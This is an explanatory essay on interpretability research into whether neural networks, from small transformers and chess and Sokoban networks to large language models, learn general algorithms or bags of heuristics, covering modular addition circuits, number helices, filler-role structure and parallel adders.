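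A sudden collapse can also come from a small, steady error rate. If a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time, it will finish 31 moves without a mistake in 86% of attempts, 255 moves in 28%, and 1,023 moves in less than 1%. A steady error rate doesn't fit all the results, since Claude got past move 100 with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. Still, a model that fails steeply on long puzzles may have a general method that it can't yet carry out reliably for hundreds of steps.

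Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were wrong and reflected a quirk in how older models were trained. He said the problem is absent from GPT-5.5 onwards and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Kambhampati, who is much more skeptical, thinks Apple had found the limit of how many steps a model's training lets it follow, but he agrees that newer models have pushed this limit further, if unevenly. On either account, the failure region that Apple measured in 2025 has since shrunk.

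### From toy failures to a general illusion

People who generalize from these studies to AI as a whole tend to argue that because a model fails at a simple task that a general algorithm would solve, the impressive things language models do are an illusion produced by memory and shortcuts. That follows only if a system must have either a fully general method or nothing of value, and most of the results fall between those extremes. The random-walk network has an incoherent map but rarely gets lost. GPT-5.2 depends on arbitrary digits for some of its puzzle score, but not for most of it.

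The evidence is also limited because the most dramatic failures come from small networks trained on a single subject. The Manhattan networks were trained only on routes through one city, and the orbit network only on coordinates. Large language models are trained on text about nearly every subject, including examples of people making mistakes and recovering, which could make them more like the random-walk network. Such broad training could also leave gaps that nobody has thought to test. Results from specialised networks can't show which is true.

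Both teams also ran small tests on general models, with poor results. In the Manhattan study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle with three people and three chairs when it had all the clues. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it usually judged at least one further clue differently depending on which set it had been given. In the orbit study, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions and ten force readings and had to fill in the other 440. Most of their answers were poor. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the test measured whether the models would recognise gravity in the numbers rather than whether they could apply Newton's law when asked. These tests suggest that general models have similar failure regions. However, they involved a few artificial tasks and models that are now old, so they reveal little about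 how large those regions are in ordinary work today.

How often a model fails also depends on who chooses the inputs. Vafa and colleagues ran a second version of the detour test in which they replaced the network's turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. When they replaced three-quarters of the turns this way, the random-walk network completed 51% of its routes, compared with 74% when the replacements were random. A model that seldom fails for ordinary users may fail much more often for someone looking for its weak points.

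## Do models also learn general algorithms?

Some neural networks learn general algorithms. The clearest case is a small transformer that adds numbers by turning them into angles. Researchers have since found systematic mechanisms in language models and in networks that play games. The strength of the evidence varies a lot, and researchers often know that a network represents something in an orderly way without knowing how it uses that representation to calculate. In at least one network, cruder preferences sometimes override the algorithm.

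### Adding numbers on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around after a fixed limit, as hours do on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task and worked out the method the models had learned.

The networks place each number on a circle. If there are $p$ numbers, the number $a$ gets the angle $\omega a$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ sets how many times the sequence goes round the circle. A network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, then combines two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

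$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b,$$

$$\sin\omega(a+b) = \sin\omega a\,\cos\omega b + \cos\omega a\,\sin\omega b.$$

Each possible answer $c$ then gets a score of

$$\cos\omega(a+b-c),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.

On the clock, each hour takes up 30°, so 9 is at 270° (cosine 0, sine −1) and 5 is at 150° (cosine −0.87, sine 0.5). The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which correspond to 60°, or two o'clock. Two o'clock scores 1, one o'clock and three o'clock score 0.87, and eight o'clock, directly opposite two, scores −1.

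One circle isn't enough for larger ranges. With 113 numbers, the range mentioned in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is almost a tie. A second circle on which the sequence goes round 20 times puts those neighbours 64° away from the answer, and adding the scores from several circles makes the right answer stand out. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight such frequencies. (Other training settings can lead to different circuits, and several researchers have proposed ways to unify them.)

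This method has a short description and treats all 12,769 pairs of numbers alike, so it is a general algorithm for this task. But nobody can test whether it would work "whatever the size", the way long division does, because the network has no tokens for numbers beyond its range.

Before learning this method, the networks memorised their training examples and did badly on new ones. Much later, their performance on new examples improved sharply, a shift researchers call *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues divided the training into three phases: memorisation; circuit formation, in which the circular mechanism gradually grew stronger; and cleanup, in which the memorising parts disappeared. *A Toy Model of Universality* explains that the visible jump came during cleanup because until then the memorised material had interfered with the general method's answers.

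So for part of the training, a test of the network's answers would have suggested only memorisation, even though the parts of a general algorithm were already in place. The pattern also appears outside transformers that read numbers as tokens. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found both the delayed shift and the trigonometric method in a network that generates images, with pictures representing the numbers.

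But these networks were trained on only one task, which had a neat solution. A language model has to predict all kinds of text, so training might never find such a method, or might use the model's limited capacity for something else.

### Number helices in language models

Two years later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reported that language models do something similar. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which overlap with the models in which Nikankin and colleagues had found heuristics. The problems were all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% of them right, GPT-J 81% and Pythia 77%. (Pythia did far better here than in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, which used larger numbers and a prompt without instructions.)

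The researchers found that a model's internal state for a number $a$ is close to a combination of nine quantities. One is $a$ itself, which gives a straight line. The other eight are

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T} \ \text{ and } \ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10 \text{ and } 100,$$

which place the number on four circles. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like the thread of a screw, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix. The circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and the circle with period 10 records the last digit.

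A model could add two numbers by adding their angles. In 36 + 59, the sum that Anthropic's researchers traced in Claude, the numbers are at 216° and 324° on the circle with period 10. These add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the numbers are at 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. But 95 and 195 have the same position on all four circles, because each period divides 100, so the model also needs the straight line or some other way to represent size.

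Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether the models rely on this shape. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the internal state for that number with the state the helix formula gives for the right number, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they used the model's real state for the right number. A formula with the same number of terms but no circles raised it by only 3.1. The helix formula did less well on multiplying by 1.5 (5.2 against 7.9), so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

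They then traced the sum through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position in the prompt. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough for GPT-J to complete 80% of the prompts. As the numbers changed, the inputs to those neurons rose and fell with the same four periods as the helices.

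### One set of neurons, two descriptions

This account overlaps with the finding that language models do arithmetic without algorithms, even though the two seem to contradict each other. A neuron that reads the circle with period 10 would be active whenever a sum ends in certain digits, which Nikankin and colleagues would call a heuristic about remainders. A neuron that reads the circle with period 100 would be active for a range of sums. Some of the heuristic neurons may therefore be the last stage of the helix method, viewed one neuron at a time. The match is incomplete, because Nikankin and colleagues also found a neuron for differences divisible by 8, which corresponds to none of the four periods.

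The disagreement is about the step before that, when the model adds the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that calculation in the model, and they note that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it in the small transformers either. The helix for the sum could come from an exact rotation or from hundreds of neurons that each handle some of the cases.

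Another, more specific reason for doubt is that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two models, even though Llama was by far the best at adding. The researchers attribute this to the different design of Llama's MLP blocks, and they accept that the clock-like method may be "one method of an ensemble". Their experiments show quite convincingly that these models represent numbers systematically, but it is plausible rather than established that the models also add them with a general algorithm.

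### Fillers and roles

In a much broader study, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for orderly structure in how networks represent lists, sentences, code and arithmetic. They started from the old puzzle of how a network records which word is in which position. If it only added together a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation.

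They tested a solution that one of them, Paul Smolensky, had proposed in 1990. Each element of a structure is a *filler*, and its position is a *role*. In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject. The representation of the whole is

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

where $f_i$ is the vector for a filler and $r_i$ is the vector for its role. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result, so that it can look like a meaningless list of numbers even though the structure is still there.

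A small example shows how this preserves order. If the letters A and C have the values 1 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), then CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while AC becomes (1, 3).

To test the idea, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation to a network's internal vectors, then replaced those vectors with the equation's output and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. They began with small networks that reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the equation could replace the whole encoding process, and all ten copies of the network still gave the right answer in at least 99.98% of cases. The equation did badly when every letter had the same role, so the equation recorded which letters were present but not their order.

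They then studied how seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B, represent the full stop after a list or sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from the full stop's vector alone. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network did this perfectly from both the model's vector and the equation's version of it. For complicated sentences, the equation's version worked better. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the network reconstructed 96% of the sentences from the equation's vectors and 71% from the model's own. The researchers conclude that the models have a noisy version of the structure that the equation expresses exactly.

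That experiment doesn't show that the language models use the structure, because a different network did the reconstructing. So the researchers ran a more demanding experiment on GPT-OSS, with six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. The arithmetic problems had the form $a + b \times c$ or $a \times b + c$, with whole numbers from −9 to 9. The researchers replaced the model's vectors for all the parts of the prompt that varied, in all 25 layers, and let the model write an answer. Its accuracy fell only slightly. The biggest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic, where accuracy had started above 96%.

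They also edited single elements. While GPT-OSS was working on −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14, they subtracted the equation's term for "3" in its role and added the term for "8" in the same role. If the edit worked, the model would answer −34, as if it had read −2 + 8 × −4. These edits worked 97.8% of the time, and so did edits that swapped the positions of two numbers. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit in all six tasks was 90.3%.

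These results are strong evidence of how GPT-OSS represents a problem, but much weaker evidence of how it solves one. The equation adds up a separate term for each symbol. No term depends on two numbers at once, so the equation can't include the product of −6 and 3 in 7 + −6 × 3. GPT-OSS presumably calculates that product while writing the answer, in activations that the researchers left alone, and it could use either a general algorithm or heuristic neurons. McCoy and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and compare their work to describing a finished feather rather than explaining how feathers grow.

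Arithmetic was also the exception in another of their tests. They withheld certain combinations of filler and role while fitting the equation, then checked whether it could predict how the network represents them. This should work only if the network combines fillers and roles systematically. If the network had learned "C in third place" as a separate item, its vector could not be predicted from other combinations. In GPT-OSS, the equation clearly passed this test on five of the six tasks, but not on arithmetic. It is therefore unclear whether the model has one way of combining any number with any position in arithmetic, or a separate representation for each combination.

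A systematic representation also doesn't guarantee systematic behaviour. The paper cites earlier experiments in which networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. A network may combine words and positions systematically for pairs that appeared in its training data but fail to do so for other pairs.

### What a better training signal did for multiplication

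In the cases so far, researchers studied whatever training happened to produce. Work on multiplication shows that the same network can learn either shortcuts or a systematic method, depending on how it is trained.

Bai and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers. When trained the ordinary way, on only questions and answers, a model got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole answers. It learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never learned most of the middle ones, much as Deng and colleagues had found in larger models. A twelve-layer network did no better.

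Long multiplication gets the middle digits from a series of running sums. Number the digits of the factors $a$ and $b$ from the right, starting at 0. For each digit $k$ of the answer, the running sum is

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \text{carry from digit } k-1.$$

The last digit of $\hat{c}_k$ goes into the answer, and the remaining digits form the next carry. For 47 × 56, the first running sum is 7 × 6 = 42, so the answer ends in 2 and the carry is 4. The second is 7 × 5 + 4 × 6 + 4 = 63, which gives a 3 and a carry of 6. The third is 4 × 5 + 6 = 26, so the answer is 2,632.

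The researchers compared the failing network with the successful one, which was the same size but had started its training with written-out steps. The successful network solved every test problem, and a probe could read the running sums from its activations much more accurately than from the failing network's. In its first layer, attention heads picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions in the text. The second layer then collected the products it needed. The network also represented the ten digits on two pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd, a variant of the circles in the addition studies.

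Bai and colleagues therefore went back to training without written-out steps, but had the network also predict the running sum at each digit of the answer. With that change alone, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy.

The networks that succeeded had the same architecture as the ones that failed, but their training rewarded different things. A University of Chicago news article therefore can't be right to attribute the original failure to the lack of an architecture for storing and retrieving intermediate results. The later networks' success weakens any argument that transformers produce shortcuts because of their architecture. The experiment also gives the skeptics some support, because ordinary training did get stuck on shortcuts, and making the network larger didn't help.

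The remedy required people who already knew the algorithm and could tell the network which intermediate values to calculate, and the researchers describe it as specific to this task. They also trained and tested only on four-digit numbers, so nobody knows whether the method would work on longer ones. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) also disputes their explanation, arguing that multiplication seems to require distant connections only because transformers read numbers as a single line of digits. When the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough.

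### Looking ahead in chess

A chess player can choose a move because it resembles good moves in similar positions, or by working out what will happen next. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of the second method in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. The researchers switched off the search and studied only the network, a transformer with 109 million parameters that processes a position once and picks a move.

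In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The sacrifice makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. The network has a separate internal state for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could check whether the state for h4 mattered before any piece had moved.

It did. They replaced the network's internal state for one square at a time with its state from a slightly altered position. Doing this in layer 10 for the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the probability of the right first move by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. The typical drop was from 50% to about 37% for the most important of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination. They also found an attention head that carries information from the second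 move's destination to the first move's. A probe could identify the second move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions, but little evidence of how often it does, because the researchers chose positions where they expected to find look-ahead. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't.

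Cruz (2025) extended the result in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding that Leela's choice of move depended on information about moves up to seven turns ahead, counting both players' turns, although the signal was weak by the seventh. Leela also seems to consider alternative lines of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often switched to the other. But the mechanism varied with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. Leela's look-ahead therefore seems to have specialised parts, unlike a hand-written search program, which would go through the same steps in every position.

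In a follow-up study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the network had the right move partway through and then changed to a wrong one.

The network still looked ahead in these positions. The tests that Jenner and colleagues used gave similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. But in the last few layers, the network shifted towards safe play. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. Playing safe is sensible in most games, but it fails in these puzzles.

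To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of adjustment raised the network's score from 88.6% to 92.4%, though the network then failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

This matters for the skeptics' argument because it makes a wrong answer weaker evidence of a missing ability. In many of the cases where Leela overlooked a checkmate in two, it had looked ahead, found the checkmate and then rejected it, so those mistakes don't show that it can't look ahead. Finding an algorithm inside a network also doesn't guarantee that the network will act on the algorithm's result.

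### Planning in Sokoban

The most detailed account of a learned planning method concerns networks trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The networks learned by trial and error, and nobody gave them a model of the game or a planning procedure.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) showed that a recurrent network playing Sokoban represents where it will push each box, and that changing this plan changes its moves. It found very little evidence that the network searches through alternatives. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also concluded that a network of this design forms plans internally. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then worked out much of how such a network plans in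 *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025).

The network contains many grids of activations, each laid out like the board. In some grids, a high value on a square means a box on that square will go in a particular direction, such as down. The network starts short paths at the boxes and targets. Small filters then lengthen each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can replace it. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

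The researchers checked that the network needs these grids by erasing the information the grids carried from one moment to the next. Erasing it from all 59 cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing it from the other 37 grids cut the share by 10.5%, while doing so for a random 37 of the 59 cut the share by 41.3%.

The procedure also nearly generalizes to larger boards. The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board by multiplying the strength of its path-lengthening filters by 1.4. The network needed this change, but the change only strengthened a procedure it had already learned. Its design probably made such a procedure easier to learn than it would be for a transformer, because the network applies the same filters at every square and runs the same layers several times before each move.

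### What researchers are likely to find

Published examples are not a random sample of what networks do, and they will over-represent simple rules if those are easier to recognise than complicated structures. A neuron that is active for results between 150 and 180 shows up as a plain band on a chart. No single chart shows a calculation spread over thousands of neurons, and researchers usually have to guess its form before they can test for it. McCoy and colleagues similarly warn that studying individual neurons won't help if a network stores information in combinations of them.

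The results of the two studies of addition depended heavily on their methods. Both examined GPT-J and Pythia, but one team compared each neuron with a list of rules and found rules, while the other looked for waves and found them. Both teams confirmed their descriptions by intervening on the models, so neither result is an illusion, but neither search was designed to detect what the other found.

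The choice of models and tasks also limits what researchers can see. Kantamneni and Tegmark mostly studied GPT-J, a model from 2021, because its neurons are easier to interpret than Llama's, and they used only numbers that fit in a single token. McCoy and colleagues chose language models that fit on one graphics processor, but their experiments on GPT-OSS still took more than 3,000 hours of processor time. Short prompts with one-token answers leave a model little room to use elaborate methods. If larger models use more complicated methods on longer problems, these experiments would not detect them.

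The choice of what to study can also favour algorithms. Modular addition appeals to researchers partly because it has an elegant solution, and Jenner and colleagues deliberately picked chess positions that call for looking ahead. Counting the published cases therefore can't establish whether networks learn mostly algorithms or mostly heuristics.

Even a single network may be impossible to classify. Leela looks ahead but also has a bias towards safe moves, and the bias isn't simply a defect. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped after different layers, the version without the last layer was rated 1,670 and the complete network 2,268, even though the last layer is where the network discards many of its winning sacrifices.

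## When does a set of local rules count as an algorithm?

These networks may be hard to classify partly because of the words used. A reader of the students' Othello report objected in a reply that "heuristics" could describe a network's separate units and "algorithm" what those units compute together, so both words could apply to the same network. For example, a program that finds legal moves can be written as a few loops over the board, but someone watching the processor run it would see only a long series of local checks. If a machine performed all the checks at once, they would have no order, and the program could look like a collection of unrelated rules.

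### A parallel adder

The reply's main example was a circuit that adds binary numbers. Each column of a binary number stands for a power of two (1, 2, 4 and so on) and contains a 0 or a 1. The school method starts on the right and passes carries from column to column, so a sum with 64 columns takes 64 steps. A parallel adder avoids this delay by working out every carry directly from the two numbers.

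Let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the digits in column $j$, counting from the right and starting at 0. A column creates a carry if both its digits are 1, and it passes on a carry if at least one of them is 1. Column $i$ therefore receives a carry if some column to its right creates one and every column in between passes it on:

$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i}\Big[(a_j \wedge b_j) \wedge \bigwedge_{j<k<i}(a_k \vee b_k)\Big].$$

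Here $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or", and the large versions combine a whole list of conditions in the same way. The answer has a 1 in column $i$ if an odd number of $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ are 1.

For numbers up to 7, which need three columns, the formula gives six rules. This is how they apply to 6 + 3, or 110 + 011 in binary:

| Rule | Carry into | Condition | True for 110 + 011? |
|---|---|---|---|
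| 1 | twos | two 1s in the ones column | no |
| 2 | fours | two 1s in the twos column | yes |
| 3 | fours | two 1s in the ones column, at least one in the twos | no |
| 4 | eights | two 1s in the fours column | no |
| 5 | eights | two 1s in the twos column, at least one in the fours | yes |
| 6 | eights | two 1s in the ones column, at least one in the twos and one in the fours | no |

The ones column has a single 1, so its answer is 1. The twos column has two 1s and no carry, which gives 0. The fours column has one 1 and a carry, which also gives 0. The eights column has only a carry, which gives 1. The result is 1001, or 9.

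On its own, rule 5 looks like a heuristic. It applies to only 12 of the 64 possible sums, those in which both numbers are 2, 3, 6 or 7 and at least one is 6 or 7. On a chart like those Nikankin and colleagues drew for neurons, it would appear as three small squares. Together, however, the six rules never produce a wrong carry.

If someone removed rule 5, the adder would get 2 + 6, 2 + 7 and 3 + 6 wrong, in either order, and still get the other 58 sums right. Selective damage like this was the best evidence from the arithmetic experiments that Llama 3 8B uses a bag of heuristics. It counts against a procedure that sends every problem through the same few units, as the long-division program would, but it is weaker evidence for a bag of heuristics because an exact parallel algorithm would suffer selective damage too.

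### The short-description test

The same reply proposed a way to tell the two apart. A circuit has a fixed size, so each input length needs its own circuit, and the circuits for different lengths can be unrelated. A family of unrelated circuits could even "solve" the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can solve in general. The circuit for length $n$ would contain the stored answer for the $n$th program, but nobody could construct the family without already having the answers. Computer scientists therefore single out *uniform* families, in which one program can generate the circuit for every length. By this standard, a set of local rules expresses an algorithm if a short description generates the right rules for every input length.

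The adder passes. Its formula produces 6 rules for three columns and 2,080 rules for 64 columns, and nobody has to list them.

The toy bag for multiples of 6 comes surprisingly close to counting as an algorithm. One description generates a correct set of rules for numbers of any length: add a point if the last digit is even, and add a point if the digits sum to any multiple of 3 possible with that many digits. For three digits, it gives the evenness rule and nine rules for digit sums from 3 to 27. The bag lacks the rules for 24 and 27, but only the missing rule for 24 matters, because the one number below 1,000 with a digit sum of 27 is 999, which is odd. An accurate description of the bag would have to say "except 24", and as numbers get longer, the exceptions soon outnumber the rules.

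A short description isn't enough by itself, since "always answer no" is short but wrong. The test is also hard to apply to a trained network, which usually handles only one range of inputs. Researchers can ask whether a description much shorter than the full list reproduces the network's rules, and whether it would still work for inputs of other sizes.

### Do the known sets of rules pass?

The rule for a legal Othello move fits in one sentence. It generates all 1,036 patterns that the students counted, and it would generate 2,256 on a 10×10 board. Othello-GPT has good detectors for most of the 1,036 patterns but not all, so a description of its actual rules would have to list the exceptions.

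The rules that track who owns each disc are harder to judge. The students' best example was a neuron that handles captures down column 4 but not column 5. That would be normal in a parallel algorithm, where a different neuron would handle column 5. The judgment depends on whether matching neurons exist for the other columns, which the students didn't establish.

In arithmetic, rules about remainders could easily form an exact algorithm. Imagine one neuron for each possible remainder of the answer after division by 7, by 11 and by 13, which makes 31 neurons. Each adds a point to every number with its remainder. For 158 the remainders are 4, 4 and 2. No other number from 0 to 1,000 has the same three, because numbers that share all three differ by a multiple of 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. The right answer therefore always gets three points and every other number gets at most two. (This is an instance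 of the Chinese remainder theorem.)

Part of Llama's arithmetic may be about this orderly. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes research which found that Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers, months, weekdays and hours using the same 28 neurons in one layer. Those neurons use circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For "eight months after June", the model computes 8 + 6 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February.

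As far as anyone can tell, the full set of rules that Nikankin and colleagues found does not count as an algorithm. Some neurons stay inactive on problems that fit their rule, and about 9% follow no rule that the researchers recognised. These exceptions count against an algorithm because each one makes the description longer. If a rule applies to 5,000 problems but its neuron stays inactive on 1,000 of them, listing the 1,000 could take much more space than stating the rule. Llama also had more matching neurons on the problems it got wrong than on those it got right. That would be odd in the adder, where one active rule is enough to produce a carry.

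Errors are weaker evidence against an algorithm when they come from faulty execution. A calculator with a loose wire still uses an algorithm. Queloz and Beckmann describe a possible case from a study with their colleague Freitas. They recovered an accurate map from the activations of a network trained on routes through Manhattan, and traced the network's mistakes to the mechanism that marks the taxi's position on that map. On detours, the mechanism marked the position too weakly, so noise could activate the wrong intersection. The mistakes alone would have suggested that the network had no proper map.

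### Sixty moves in eight layers

An ordinary Othello program updates the board after every move, which can mean 60 updates in a row. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and some of them must also compute the legal moves.

The order of the layers mostly prevents the network from saving work by reusing the boards it computed after earlier moves. Suppose it finishes the board for move 20 in layer 5 (of layers 0 to 7). At move 21, layer 5 can't use that board, because a layer receives only what lower layers have produced. Layer 6 could use it to compute the board for move 21, and layer 7 could use that board to compute the one for move 22, but then no layers are left for move 23.

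The network therefore has to rely on partly computed information about earlier boards. This rules out some designs that a programmer would find natural, such as a component that only calculates flips. Which discs a move flips depends on who owns them, which depends on earlier flips, so the component would need its own finished output as input. Several people in the discussion suspected that a cleaner method might not fit, and that fallible rules that correct one another might be close to the best design available. They had no proof, and one admitted to not having thought very hard about alternatives.

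A parallel adder avoids working through the columns one at a time, although addition also seems to require it. This is possible because each column can only create a carry, pass one on or stop one, so the combined effect of a long row of columns is easy to summarise. An Othello move can flip discs in up to eight directions, depending on the colour of every disc along the way, and nobody in the discussion offered a comparable summary for Othello.

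So the untidiness of Othello-GPT may partly reflect how few steps it has, not just a failure to learn something better. A language model that writes out intermediate steps is less limited, because each token it writes goes back in at the first layer.

### Different circuits, one template

Small networks that learn modular addition by placing numbers on a circle are a better-studied case. Researchers have described two mechanisms in these networks. "Clock" networks add the angles of the two numbers. "Pizza" networks average the two points, which gives a point inside the circle.

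McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of one *abstract algorithm*, a general strategy that leaves the details open. They compare it to breadth-first search, which explores a graph by visiting all the neighbours of a starting point, then their neighbours, and so on. One programmer may store the points in a queue and another in a linked list. Their machine code will differ, but both programs carry out the same search.

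They argue that the shared strategy is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. As the input numbers change, each neuron's input rises and falls in a wave. With 66 numbers and a wave that repeats every 6, the neuron responds equally to all numbers that have the same remainder after division by 6. Because 67 is prime, 67 numbers can't be divided into exact groups like these, so the neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, more strongly to some than to others. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other groups, and the groups overlap at the right answer.

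McCracken and colleagues' mathematics implies that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the number of possible answers. When they trained networks on ranges that differed by several orders of magnitude, the number of frequencies followed a logarithmic curve. In networks with one to four layers, they also replaced the neurons with idealised waves, and in many training set-ups accuracy did not fall. Networks trained on 66 numbers tended to use the frequencies that give exact groups.

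This comes closer to passing the short-description test than anything yet found in a large language model. The researchers trained a separate network for each range, which produced an actual family of circuits, and one template described them all. A single neuron is still a crude local rule that boosts many wrong answers along with the right one. The template does not specify which frequencies a network will use, so it describes the method but not the exact circuit.

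*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, cast doubt on whether Clock and Pizza are distinct at all. The researchers studied all the neurons with the same frequency as one group. They included two trained networks from the original study, one Clock and one Pizza. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the group, and both had the disc shape that was supposed to be unique to Pizza networks. They conclude that the pure Clock mechanism does not arise naturally in practice. The finding that networks arrange the numbers in a circle is not in doubt, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies in which they did.

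The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system like this: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the parts that carry out the procedure. For the adder, these are addition, the method of anticipating carries, and the individual logic gates. A finding that one neuron responds to sums between 240 and 270 describes only a part. To show that the model has no algorithm, which is a claim about the procedure, one also needs evidence about how the parts fit together.

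### When everything is a bag of heuristics

The criticism also applies in reverse, because with enough rules, anyone can describe any computation on a finite set of inputs as a bag of heuristics. At the extreme, with one rule per input, 90,601 rules would give the answer to every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 300. The same list would describe a model that used a perfect algorithm. If "bag of heuristics" can mean this, the term fits every model and can't be used to predict anything. The forum post that declared such a bag to be "All You Need" conceded that this was the theory's biggest weakness.

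A commenter on that post suggested putting limits on the rules. For example, each rule might depend on fewer than five rules below it, influence fewer than five above it, and pass on at most 30 bits. The numbers were only illustrations, but any such limit makes the claim falsifiable. If each carry rule may depend on at most two columns, no set of these rules can add three-column binary numbers perfectly, because the carry out of the third column in 1 + 7 depends on all three columns. Any two-column rule that was active for 1 + 7 would also be active for some sum that doesn't need that carry.

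Another possible requirement is independence. If two rules are independent, removing both should cause as many errors as the total from removing each one separately. The adder fails this requirement. It gets 10 sums wrong without rule 4 and 6 wrong without rule 5, but 19 wrong without both, rather than 16. The extra three are 6 + 6, 6 + 7 and 7 + 6, which the adder gets right as long as it has either rule.

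Nikankin and colleagues' claim about Llama was specific enough to test because it predicted which neurons each problem would depend on, but it can't yet be used to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes the simpler hypothesis that a language model writing the first digit of a sum estimates the carry from the next column alone. For 147 + 293, that column is enough, because the middle digits sum to 13 and must produce a carry. For 147 + 255, the middle digits sum to 9, so the carry depends on the last column, and the model would have to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. Such a model has the adder's rules for neighbouring columns but none of the rules that span more columns.

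They tested this on Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, which write one digit at a time, with five sets of 100 problems. The models had particular trouble with the first digit in the two sets where the middle digits summed to 9, one with a carry and one without. While the models were producing the first digit, probes could read the last digit of the answer at most 24% of the time. Llama 3 8B writes three digits at once, but it showed the same weakness when six-digit sums forced it to use two tokens.

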